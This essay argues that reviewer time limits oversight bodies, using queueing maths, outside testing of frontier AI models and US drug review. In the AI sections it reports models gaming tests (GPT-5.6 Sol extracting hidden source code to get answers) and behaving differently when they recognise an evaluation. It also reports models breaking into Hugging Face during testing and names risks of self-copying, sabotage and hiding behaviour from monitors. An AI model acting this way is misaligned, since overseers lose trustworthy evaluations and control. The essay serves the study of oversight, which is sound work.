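# Reviewer attention as a limit on oversight institutions

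## What it means for reviewers' time to limit oversight

Specialist bodies check many products before they reach the public and monitor some of them afterwards. Drug regulators read the results of clinical trials, patent examiners compare applications with earlier inventions, securities regulators search trading records for manipulation, and a newer group of evaluators tests AI models for dangerous abilities before release. This work needs people who know what to look for, and training them takes a long time. Reviewer attention means the hours of skilled human judgement that an oversight body can spend on the things it must check. When the number of products to check grows faster than those hours, some part of the oversight has to suffer. It is easy to ask which part suffers first and forget to ask whether more hours would have prevented it.

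The best-known statement of the underlying idea comes from a 1971 essay by the economist Herbert Simon, which Conversable Economist's blog post *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) quotes at length. Simon argued that information uses up the attention of whoever receives it, much as rabbits use up lettuce. As a result, "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", and somebody has to ration what is left. *Attention and Organizations*, Jonaityte and Warglien's survey of how organizations allocate attention, starts from the same passage.

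Simon added that most of the cost of information falls on the recipient. A newspaper reader spends the cover price and the time it takes to read, and the time is usually worth more. Similarly, when a company files a document with a regulator, the company pays for the writing and the regulator pays for the reading. Simon also said that a new computer or department relieves the rest of an organization only if it takes in more information than it puts out. An assistant who condenses ten test logs into one page saves a reviewer time, but one who adds a commentary to each log gives the reviewer more to read.

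Simon was thinking of managers, who can leave much of what reaches them unread and can also put off decisions. His father's rule for people facing a fast talker was "Never sign in the presence of a salesman." It works because the customer is free to come back tomorrow, but a reviewer may not be able to wait. A review clock is a fixed period within which a reviewer must decide, and a default rule determines whether an item goes ahead or waits if the reviewer does not object. The backlog is the set of items not yet decided. Triage means deciding which items get full review, which get a lighter check and which get none. Reviewer attention is the binding constraint on a body's oversight when more attention would improve the result and relaxing any other limit would not.

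### Without a deadline, waiting times jump

In a body with no review deadline, every item waits its turn. The simplest model in queueing theory, M/M/1, has one reviewer, items that arrive at random, and review times that vary at random around an average. If the reviewer can finish μ items a month and λ items arrive, the average item spends 1/(μ − λ) months waiting and being reviewed. With a capacity of 10 items a month, the formula gives these figures.

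| Arrivals per month | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time in the system | Average number of items in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.2 months | 1 |
| 8 | 80% | 0.5 months | 4 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 months | 19 |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 months | 99 |
| 11 | 100% | no stable average | grows by about one a month |

Going from 5 arrivals a month to 8 adds about nine days to the average delay, while going from 9.5 to 9.9 adds eight months. This happens because arrivals bunch, and a busy fortnight leaves a queue that reviewers can clear only in their spare time. Near full capacity, they have hardly any. In this model, the average delay stays at half a month only because reviewers are idle a fifth of the time, which a budget office may see as waste.

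When arrivals exceed capacity, the backlog keeps growing and has no stable average. At 11 arrivals a month, it reaches about 12 after a year, and if arrivals then drop to 9, it takes roughly another year to clear. An oversight body can therefore still be late long after a surge has ended. Real offices have many reviewers, overtime and the freedom to reorder the queue, so their numbers will differ, but waits generally climb steeply near full capacity when arrivals are irregular.

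The table holds arrivals steady. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) examines what happens when they keep growing. Naito multiplies the number of submissions by the hours each one needs and compares the total with the hours available, so ten submissions that each take twice as long to check count as much as twenty. If the load grows by a fixed percentage a year while capacity grows by a fixed amount, the load eventually exceeds capacity, however large the initial surplus. With the load growing at 30% a year and capacity otherwise flat, doubling the staff delays that point by 2.6 years, and even a permanent 95% cut in the load delays it by only 11.4 years. Slowing the growth helps far more, since halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time left.

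The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't establish that load will outgrow capacity in practice. Naito calls the inequality between the two an uncalibrated hypothesis, and one of the paper's corollaries shows that capacity never falls behind if it compounds as fast as the load. Naito also limits the argument to fields where anybody may submit, such as patents, lawsuits and academic papers. The load on a regulator that deals with a few large developers may instead grow in steps or level off.

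### With a fixed deadline, depth gives way

When the deadline is fixed, reviewers can't extend the review to fit the work, so they spend fewer hours on each item. Outside testers of AI models often face this limit because they have only a short window before release, and regulators face it when they must finish a review within a set time.

Suppose a team has 4,000 reviewer hours a year. It can spend 500 hours on each of 8 models, or 250 on each of 16. Suppose also that each model has one serious flaw, and that the chance of missing it falls exponentially with review time, to e^(−kh) after h hours. If the team misses 10% of flaws at 500 hours, the miss rate at 250 hours is the square root of 0.10, or about 0.32, because halving the hours halves the exponent. Going from 8 models to 16 therefore raises the expected number of missed flaws from 8 × 0.10 = 0.8 a year to 16 × 0.32, or about 5.

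Doubling the number of models therefore produces six times as many misses. If the team had still spent 500 hours on each model, there would have been 1.6 misses. The other 3.5 or so come from spending less time on each model. Reducing the total to 0.8 again would take about 650 hours for each of the 16 models, or 10,400 hours, which would require a team 2.6 times the size of the original.

The team's own records would show its best year so far, because it now finds about 11 flaws a year with 16 models, up from 7.2 when it had 8. But those records count only the flaws it found. Naito makes the general point that institutions learn from the errors they catch, and that missed errors leave no trace until something goes wrong.

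Triage can help only if reviewers know which models are less likely to be flawed before anyone tests them. If all 16 models are equally likely to be flawed, giving 500 hours each to half of them and none to the rest raises expected misses to 8.8. But if 8 of the 16 are minor updates, each with only a one-in-ten chance of a serious flaw, spreading the hours evenly leaves about 2.8 expected misses, while concentrating them on the 8 major models leaves 1.6.

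This is an illustration, and nobody has measured such a curve for AI testing. It assumes that each further hour has the same chance of finding a flaw that earlier hours missed, that the models are equally hard to test, and that the team learns nothing from one model that helps with the next. Halving the time would hurt more than the formula implies if the first 200 hours go on setting up the tests. It would hurt less if most flaws turn up in the first week, or if last month's tests work on this month's model.

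Radiology comes closest to testing the example, because each scan is a separate item and a second reader can establish what the first one missed. In a small 2015 experiment, five radiologists read one set of abdominal CT scans at their normal speed and a comparable set twice as fast. Major misses rose from 6 in 60 to 16 in 60. That is close to the jump in the example, but with five readers the match may well be luck. Brady (2016) reports in *Error and discrepancy in radiology* that errors in reading body CT scans rise substantially once a radiologist passes 20 cases in a day.

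Other findings point to a much weaker effect. *Computed tomographic colonography*, a study of 4,862 bowel scans, links 16% more reading time per scan to only a 1% higher rate of polyp detection. The study compares radiologists who chose their own pace, so it cannot show how any one of them would perform under pressure. Brady also notes that errors barely fell in studies of easier working conditions, with adjusted hours, less pressure on pace and fewer interruptions. Time may matter a great deal below some minimum and not much above it, which would reconcile these results. In that case, the exponential curve overestimates how well a badly rushed team performs and how much a team with enough time would gain from more.

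### How an overloaded body gives way

Delay and shallow review are the two cases that are easy to calculate. In practice, an overloaded body has other options, and it can combine them.

- It can keep its standards and let items wait, so that the backlog grows.
- It can check every item less deeply, by reading summaries instead of data or running fewer tests.
- It can narrow the scope, looking for some kinds of harm and leaving others out.
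- It can neglect work that has no deadline. Post-release oversight, the monitoring and correction of products already in use, is an obvious candidate, because no applicant is waiting for the answer.
- It can turn to delegated review, in which the regulated firm or a private party does the checking on the overseer's behalf.
- It can let the default rule decide. If an item goes ahead unless somebody objects, a reviewer who runs out of time has approved it.

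A review body's rules influence how it responds when reviewers are short of time. If it has no deadline and items wait until it decides, it will tend to delay decisions. If the same body has a deadline, it will tend to review items less thoroughly. A legal presumption can further influence the result. US patent law, for example, requires the examiner to show why an applicant should not get a patent.

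Individuals respond to overload in much the same ways. *Coping with Information Load* (Rudd and Rudd, 1986) describes library users who skimmed, settled for the first few sources, kept to a narrow specialism or handed the search to somebody else. The review also suggests that overload is not always harmful. In early psychology experiments, people's output generally rose as they received more information, then fell at very high levels. Later work on consumers and clinical psychologists mostly found that more information improved judgement or left it unchanged. But the people in those later studies had no time limit, whereas many of the earlier experiments made subjects take in everything at a set rate. An oversight body that must examine every item by a deadline looks more like the earlier experiments, while the later studies are a better guide to one that can choose what to examine and when.

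A backlog is much easier to see than shallow review, because anybody can count it and applicants complain about it. Shallow review produces decisions on time, so it looks like efficiency. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for companies whose AI agents act across organizational boundaries, proposes exposing shallow review by slipping known errors into the stream of approvals and measuring how many the reviewers catch. It also recommends a maximum load for each reviewer. When the load exceeds that maximum, the company must slow the flow, pause its less important agents or add reviewers.

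### Telling a shortage of attention from other shortages

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the human capacity to verify work is the binding constraint on growth in an economy of AI agents. In their model, the cost of automating a task keeps falling, while the need for human time and experience limits how far the cost of checking it can fall. The argument is plausible for an economy as a whole, but it cannot show that time is what a particular regulator lacks, because the scarcity of human time is one of the model's premises.

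At least four limits other than reviewers' time can weaken oversight in the same way. The first to rule out is a lack of legal authority, since another month of testing doesn't help a reviewer who finds a dangerous flaw but has no power to stop the release. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) requires that overseers have both the authority to decide freely and the time to use it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also treats the power to stop or reverse an agent's actions separately from the reviewer's workload.

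Reviewers' access to the product can also limit oversight. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out scientific research, concludes that human oversight catches these systems' errors only when, among other things, the human observes the right layer of the work. A reviewer who sees only the finished paper may never find a mistake in the data processing, however long they read. Computing power can be a limit too, since a team without enough machines to run a model through thousands of long tasks cannot use extra testers.

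Reviewers also need to know how to test. Brady describes an experiment in which 24 experienced radiologists searched lung scans for nodules. In the last scan, the researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the 24 did not report it, though eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked straight at it. They had the time and the image, but no reason to look for a gorilla. Evaluators who do not know what form a dangerous ability will take are in a similar position.

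Development economists have a method for this kind of problem, called growth diagnostics. Rodrik, one of its originators, explains that it starts from the view that some constraints matter more than others and that reformers should find the most serious ones first. In *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, Santos and Hani apply the method to schooling, where the consequences of a wrong diagnosis are easy to see. Ghana's schooling expanded greatly after 1970 while its income per head stagnated. Thailand's income boomed even though it made the least progress in schooling of the countries they compare. Education may still have been worth having in Ghana, but something else was evidently holding growth back.

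Reviewers' time limits oversight if more reviewer hours alone would change what the oversight body catches, what it decides or how long it takes. More pages of findings are not enough, since extra hours nearly always produce them. If a body gains staff and new legal powers together, a better outcome doesn't show that staff time was the limit. Whether reviewers' time is the limit can also depend on the period considered. Ten more testers cannot make up for a missing method in a month, but they might invent one in three years.

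The same literature offers some indirect signs for cases where nobody has run the experiment. Santos and Hani set out four from *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice* (Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner, 2008): the scarce input has a high price, changes in its supply accompany changes in the result, people make an effort to get around the shortage, and activities that need little of the input do better than those that need a lot. By analogy, an oversight body short of attention would be likely to pay heavily for experienced reviewers and hand off whatever checking it can. Simple products would get through review while complicated ones stalled. These signs are not conclusive, because firms also like delegated review for being more favorable to them, and complicated products may stall because nobody knows how to judge them.

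The second sign, a change in reviewer hours followed by a change in results, is the closest to a direct test. It works best when hours vary for reasons unrelated to the items under review. A simple before-and-after comparison is weaker, because a legislature that pays for more reviewers may impose new deadlines in the same law, making it hard to tell which change affected the results.

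## Outside testers of frontier AI models and the time they get

Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable of their time, do most of the safety testing themselves. Many also let outside organizations test a model before its public release. This pre-deployment evaluation covers dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and dangerous behavior, such as deceiving the people who supervise the model.

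Five organizations do much of the outside testing. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which Britain set up in November 2023, is part of the government's technology department, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the US Department of Commerce. METR, a nonprofit, mainly measures how much work models can do on their own, especially in AI research. Apollo Research tests whether models scheme against their overseers, and SecureBio tests for biological skills that could help someone make a weapon. Their work overlaps; for example, CAISI and UK AISI both tested GPT-5 before OpenAI released it in August 2025, examining the model's hacking, biological and chemical abilities and its safeguards, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025).

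Developers take part in outside testing voluntarily. By May 2026 CAISI had agreements with five leading US developers, according to Doolpa's *CAISI Signs Pre-Deployment AI Testing Deals with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* (2026). METR tests Anthropic's models under an unpaid agreement, though Anthropic, OpenAI and others have given METR model access and tokens, the units of text they use to measure usage.

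### What a test round involves

A round starts when the developer gives testers a checkpoint, a version of the model saved at some point in training. Testers usually reach it through an API, a connection that lets their own programs send it requests. How much of the model they can see also matters. For GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from June 2026, METR (2026) had access to the final checkpoint, to a version without safety restrictions, and to the raw chain of thought, the text that a model writes while working out an answer.

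The testers also need tasks, preferably before the checkpoint arrives. A good task can be scored, is hard enough that the best models might fail it, and is close enough to real work that success would mean something. People still design these tasks. METR recently asked models to invent new evaluations, but its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

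Next, testers try to get the model to show its full ability, a step called elicitation. They adjust the prompts, give the model tools and build a scaffold, the software that lets it act over many steps. A poor scaffold can make a strong model look weak. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report published with the model, describes an automated test in which the model scored more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold as with the standard one. An outside team with a week to test a model is unlikely to find such a scaffold unless the developer shares it.

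Running the tasks takes mostly computing power, but somebody has to work out what the model did. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if those attempts were discarded (with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400), and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. Software can help to find cheating, and METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning had already caught many cases. But people decided what counted as cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol and how to score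 it, and the scoring changed the estimate by a factor of more than 20.

Finally, the testers have to judge all the evidence together, including evidence they did not collect. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied primarily on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR supplemented this with its own tests. More computing power would not have helped it decide how much to trust the questionnaire answers.

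### How long the testers get

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects the testing windows that developers and testers have disclosed up to April 2026. Miclchen made the list with the help of Claude Opus 4.6 and only spot-checked it, but the list quotes the original document for nearly every figure. One figure has some outside support, since the Future of Life Institute also puts the longest window for GPT-5 at between two and three weeks. The last three rows below come from METR's reports on Mythos 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026) and Claude Mythos 5.2 (METR, 2026).

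| Model and release | Outside tester | Documented time | Original document |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Individual experts | Recruitment began about 7 months before launch; length of access not stated | OpenAI's system card |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | External groups | "A number of weeks" | Google's technical report |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Individual experts | About 2.5 months before launch, inferred from dates | OpenAI's system card |
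| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | METR's report |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week | METR's report |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | OpenAI's system card |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | Both |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | METR's report |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | At most 7 days | Anthropic's system card |
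| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | METR's report |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | Anthropic's system card |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | Anthropic's system card |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | OpenAI's system card |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | METR's report |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | METR's report |
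| Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | METR | Findings dated 47 days before release | METR's report |

Testers' time with models has both risen and fallen. METR, the tester that appears most often, had about a week in the earliest cases, up to three weeks for OpenAI's models in the spring and summer of 2025, and about two weeks in most cases since. UK AISI's time with Anthropic's models fell from 8 days to 3 working days between two releases ten weeks apart. Since 2024, only GPT-5 has come near the 20 business days that are appropriate for most tests under the EU's code of practice. METR first got access to it four weeks before the launch.

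The table may also be a poor sample. Miclchen left out models whose developers disclosed no duration, and a company that gave testers two days has less reason to publish the figure than one that gave them a month, though testers who feel rushed have a reason to publicize it. The table also omits models that got no outside testing, as well as the GPT-6 and Gemini 4 models of autumn 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on alignment tests by UK AISI and Apollo Research, but knowing who tested a model isn't enough to tell whether they had adequate time.

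These figures also don't measure reviewer attention directly. Ten business days could mean ten people working full time or one person checking in between other projects. Eight days may be enough to run a finished set of biology questions but far too short to investigate whether a model is deceptive. As miclchen points out, testers who get access seven days before a launch have less than seven days to test, because the developer needs their findings before the launch.

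Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic released eleven new or updated models or model families in eleven weeks. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on November 18, 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks (Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026)). OpenAI published safety documents for GPT-6 Astra on September 3, for updated Sol and Luna models on October 7 (OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026)), for GPT-6.1 Terra on October 26 (OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026)) and for GPT-6.2 on November 17 (OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026)). Anthropic accounted for the other three releases.

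An outside tester that gave each of them ten business days would need 110 days, and the period had 57, so the tester would have to run about two rounds at once without a break. In practice, nobody tests everything, and a minor update may need only a few repeat tests. OpenAI covered Terra with an addendum to an earlier card. But choosing what to test in this way depends on the developer's description of what has changed.

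METR's September schedule gives some idea of its workload. It published its findings on Mythos 5.1 on September 1 and on Opus 5.5 on September 22, and its observations on Mythos 5.2 date from September 23. METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) shares two of its three authors with METR's large November study of model abilities, which had eleven contributors. Such overlap would be normal in a small group of specialists, whether it had too much to do or a comfortable workload.

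### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on Thursday, February 5, 2026. Apollo Research had received a first checkpoint on Saturday, January 24, and another on Monday, January 26, so it had at most eight full working days before the launch. According to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that it had less time than that to test.

Apollo's preliminary tests found no egregious misalignment, but the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. This made the good behavior hard to interpret, because a model that behaves well only because it has recognized a test can produce the same transcripts as one that would behave well anyway. Apollo would have had to develop new experiments to tell the two apart. It expected these to take "a significant amount of time" and decided not to give a formal assessment at that stage. Anthropic reported the decision in the system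 card and released the model.

Apollo lacked a method as well as time. Another two weeks might have produced an assessment, but it isn't obvious that they would have been enough to invent a method. Extra staff during the eight-day window would probably have helped even less. If the problem was a shortage of attention, the shortage was mostly outside the testing window. More staff the previous autumn might have helped a great deal, because experiments of this kind can be prepared before a model arrives and reused for the next one.

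Anthropic's own staff were under pressure too, and the card has a section on "evaluation integrity under time pressure". The company concluded that Opus 4.6's benchmark scores had roughly reached the point where they could no longer easily rule out dangerous research ability, so the decision relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of the 16 thought the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher with current or near-future tools, but some thought it might with sufficiently powerful ones. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews these cards at length, agreed with the release but warned in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic's process was breaking down and could not be relied on to get the next major model right.

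### Harder models need more work per test

In July 2026 Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported complaints from several testers. Some had far less time than before, in certain cases days instead of weeks. Larger tests were using so much computing power that they were becoming too expensive. Researchers often shared one API connection with other testing groups, so they hit its usage limits before they could finish a thorough evaluation. The testers have an interest in longer windows and better access, and the table above does not show a general fall from weeks to days. But several of the testing periods it lists are short enough to explain the complaints.

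Testers also run out of hard enough tasks. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit on what the model could do. It could not find one, and wrote that it would need to develop more hard tasks to find the limit by testing alone. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request to build a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark. He said that doing it responsibly would mean buying details of unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments.

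METR returned to the problem in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. The time horizon on largely software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR had added longer tasks and more open-ended ones, some of which require judgement that no program can check.

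Rating longer tasks can take a lot of human time, because METR rates a task by how long people take to do it. Suppose it wants 50 tasks near the limit of current models and asks three people to attempt each one. In March 2025, when that limit was about an hour, the job would have taken 150 hours of skilled work. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's new tasks, and the same job at that length would take 4,050 hours, or about two working years for one person. If the limit keeps doubling every 3.6 months, the total will grow about tenfold each year.

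The numbers of tasks and people in this calculation are invented, and METR has ways to save time. It can estimate how long a task would take instead of timing people, and it already has estimates for some of its new tasks. It can also reuse tasks until models solve them all. Even so, the calculation suggests that testers have work that doesn't appear on the release calendar. The number of models and the hours each one needs, the two parts of Naito's measure, are both rising.

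### Would more reviewers help?

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies let outside testers in by choice and "as a result, you have to stay on their good side." Chan thinks this leads to short testing windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks. If Chan is right, doubling METR's staff would not lengthen the windows.

The best evidence for Chan's view came in September 2026, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to UK AISI (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). The company had never left the institute out before, and more British reviewers would not have made up for the lack of access. Its reasons are unclear. At launch only US organizations could use Mythos 5.1, and earlier that summer the US government had temporarily banned exports of the previous generation, so the decision may not have been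 entirely Anthropic's. UK AISI was again among the testers for Mythos 5.2, whose system card is reviewed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Voluntary access also gives companies a say over what testers publish. OpenAI could have legally stopped METR from sharing any conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol that relied on confidential information. METR reported no objectionable changes, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". Anthropic had the right to veto the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, though it removed nothing. Companies have a fair reason for some control, since testers see trade secrets, and OpenAI describes its review as a check of confidentiality and accuracy. Still, testers who expect to need access again soon have a reason to soften their criticism.

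But a legal right to test would not have produced the harder tasks that METR needed for Mythos 5, or the experiments that Apollo needed for Opus 4.6. It might have made the shortage of reviewers more obvious. UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, which came out two days after Mythos 5.1. If Anthropic had been required to submit Mythos 5.1 too, the institute would have had two of the world's most capable models to examine at about the same time.

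Too little computing power and shared API limits are simpler obstacles. Developers could fix both quite cheaply by giving each group its own connection and a larger allowance. That would show how much more the same people could do in the same ten days. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

Models that recognize tests are a harder problem, because neither money nor access solves it. In Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2, reviewers with access to the model's internal workings judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic did not report how the awareness changed the model's behavior, or even in which direction. An outside tester given more transcripts would still find the same share of them difficult to interpret.

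The evidence that reviewer attention is the main limit on AI testing is much stronger for the work between rounds than for the testing window itself. During the window, the developer usually sets the limits by deciding when access starts, how much the testers can run and what they can see, so more reviewers would add little until those terms improve. Between rounds, skilled people have to build harder tasks and work out how to test a model that can detect that it is being tested. A longer window would do only limited good if testers arrived with tasks that were too easy for the model.

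METR's recent work on Anthropic comes closest to an experiment. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on far more internal information than METR had for its September observations on Mythos 5.2, and METR refers readers to the later assessment for its broader understanding. But METR also had more time to think, so the improvement doesn't show whether it had previously lacked information or time.

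### The case for testing before release day

Some evaluators think the debate over how long testers get before a launch focuses on the wrong date. In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that a powerful AI model can do harm while it is still inside the company. Thieves can steal it, employees can misuse it in secret, and the model itself might sabotage research or try to copy itself elsewhere. Testing just before launch is too late for these risks, though it makes sense for cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who use them. METR therefore wanted developers to test for dangerous abilities earlier, at the latest before widespread internal use. It also called for forecasts of the next model's abilities, better security and monitoring, and more disclosure about unreleased models.

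Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, made a similar argument in 2026, writing that a "smart misaligned model will cause harm during training or internal evals already." For example, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a safety test that July. Because the breach happened during testing, a longer pre-release window would not have prevented it and might have given the models more opportunities to cause harm.

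In its footnotes, METR accepted that tests before release can prevent harm by outside users, such as cybercrime, and called them likely necessary but insufficient. Another weakness of early tests is that the checkpoint may differ from the product. Anthropic found that different snapshots of Opus 4.6 were strongest in different areas, and used the highest score from any of them. This is a sensible precaution when estimating ability, but it does not work for safeguards, which must be effective in the version released to the public.

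UK AISI could not properly test the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards before release, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had fixed the issue and that its own outside testers had confirmed that the launch version blocked all verified serious hacking jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions). That may well be true, but UK AISI had no chance to check it, and an evaluation three months earlier could not have settled it either.

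Testing inside a company can save reviewers time, because assessing its whole research program every few months takes roughly the same effort whether the company releases two models in that period or six. It also lets testers study things they can't see through an API. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR worried that further training might teach models to hide bad behavior from monitoring, and said that traditional pre-release testing could not rule this out because doing so would require deep access to internal systems.

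But deeper access has so far come with more secrecy. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its October assessment, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but outsiders still have to take much of the reasoning on trust. This kind of testing also remains voluntary, so Chan's objection still applies. If anything, such testing makes the testers more dependent on the company.

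### What gave way first

When time ran short, testers did less. Releases were not delayed, and no backlog of untested models built up in public view. METR described its work on Mythos 5 as a preliminary evaluation with a "minimal set of tasks". For Opus 5.5 it used five tasks, and did not try to assess the model's alignment or verify whether it had crossed any of Anthropic's own risk thresholds. Jurkovic and colleagues called their October review "relatively lightweight" because they had worked only from Anthropic's internal report. METR deserves credit for stating these limits plainly. A reader who sees only that an outside group tested the model would not know about them.

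The testers' independence suffered as well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 notes that METR's external testing was consistent with the company's own view that the risk from automated research was low. But METR based that assessment primarily on Anthropic's benchmark scores and answers. Their agreement is some evidence, since METR could have found the answers unconvincing, but it is much weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations would be.

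METR had six days with o1-preview in September 2024, when new models came out far less often than in autumn 2026, so fast releases cannot have started the shortage of testing time. Even then, testers short of time gave up depth first.

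## US drug review: the backlog, the fees and the deadlines

Outside testers of AI models cannot delay a release, so they test less thoroughly when they run short of time. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the power to delay, because no company may sell a new drug in the United States until the agency approves it. Before 1992 the agency had no binding deadline for deciding, so applications waited when it fell behind. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies for reviews, and in return the agency promised to review applications by set deadlines.

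### How the FDA reviews a drug

A company that wants to test a new drug on people first sends the FDA its animal results and a plan for the trial. The trial may begin 31 days later unless the agency decides that it is unsafe, according to *FDA Drug Approval* (1995), a report by GAO, the auditing arm of Congress. A trial therefore goes ahead even if nobody at the FDA has examined it. After the trials, however, the company submits a new drug application and can't sell the drug until the FDA approves it.

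The FDA first checks whether the application is complete enough to review. A team of specialists then reviews it, usually including a physician, a chemist, a microbiologist, a pharmacologist, a toxicologist and a statistician. They assess whether the drug is safe and effective for the use on its label and whether the company can manufacture it reliably.

Each round of review ends with a letter. An approval letter lets the company sell the drug. An "approvable" letter means the FDA will approve the drug if the company settles certain issues, and a "nonapprovable" letter gives the reasons for withholding approval. The company can answer either of these last two with new analyses or even a new trial, which starts another round. Approval time, the usual measure of speed, runs from the first submission to approval, so it includes the months the company spends preparing its answers.

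### The backlog before 1992

GAO found that companies submitted 142 applications in 1987, and that those approved took an average of 33 months. The average time to a decision was also 33 months with unsuccessful applications included. In a steady queue, the number of open items equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average wait, so these figures imply about 390 open applications at any time (142 a year × 2.75 years). This is a rough estimate, because the queue was not steady and some applications were waiting for the company.

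The FDA's 2005 white paper *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)* describes the agency's earlier drug review as understaffed, slow and unpredictable, without enough money to give every reviewer a computer. Only 8% of new drugs were launched first in the United States between 1980 and 1992. Pressure grew during the AIDS epidemic, when Americans were getting new AIDS drugs later than patients elsewhere. At the time, the FDA told Congress that the delay was due to limits on its ability to hire and support reviewers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act*.

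An agency that wants a bigger budget has a reason to blame slow reviews on a lack of money. The Cato Institute's *How Have User Fees Affected FDA* objected that there was little evidence that changes in the FDA's budget had affected review speed before the fees.

Approval times had also begun to fall. Applications from 1992 took 19 months on average, 14 months less than those from 1987. GAO did not try to establish the cause, and warned that its data came too early to show the full effect of the fees. Fewer applications were arriving, which probably helped, and the first reviewers funded by the fees may have sped up some of the 1992 applications. With 103 applications in 1992 and an average of 18 months to a decision, the same calculation gives about 155 open applications, 60% fewer than before.

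A shortage of reviewers was probably one cause of the backlog, though the evidence does not show that it was the main one. GAO applied the deadlines that the FDA accepted in 1992 to applications from 1987 and found that the agency would have made 72% of its decisions on time, even though approval took 33 months. Timely decisions could still add up to a slow approval because many applications needed more than one round of review. The FDA took 304 formal actions on those 142 applications, an average of more than two each. Extra reviewers can shorten a round, but the number of rounds depends largely on the quality of the application. Companies also accounted for about a fifth of the total time on the drugs that won approval.

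### Fees in return for deadlines

Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) of 1992, companies pay a fee with most applications and annual fees for their factories and products. The FDA could at first spend the money only on reviewing drugs. It also had to maintain its own spending on that work, so that the fees would add to public money rather than replace it.

*Deadline Effects in Regulatory Drug Review* (Carpenter, Bowers and colleagues, 2007) describes the deadlines the FDA agreed to in return for fees. By 1997, the FDA was to review and act on 90% of standard applications within 12 months and 90% of priority applications within 6. After Congress renewed the program that year, the deadline for standard applications fell in steps, reaching 10 months in 2002. The FDA does not have to approve a drug when the deadline arrives. But the program expires every five years unless Congress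 renews it, and by 2001 the fees paid for about half of all drug review. If the FDA had missed its goals, it might have lost the money for many of its reviewers.

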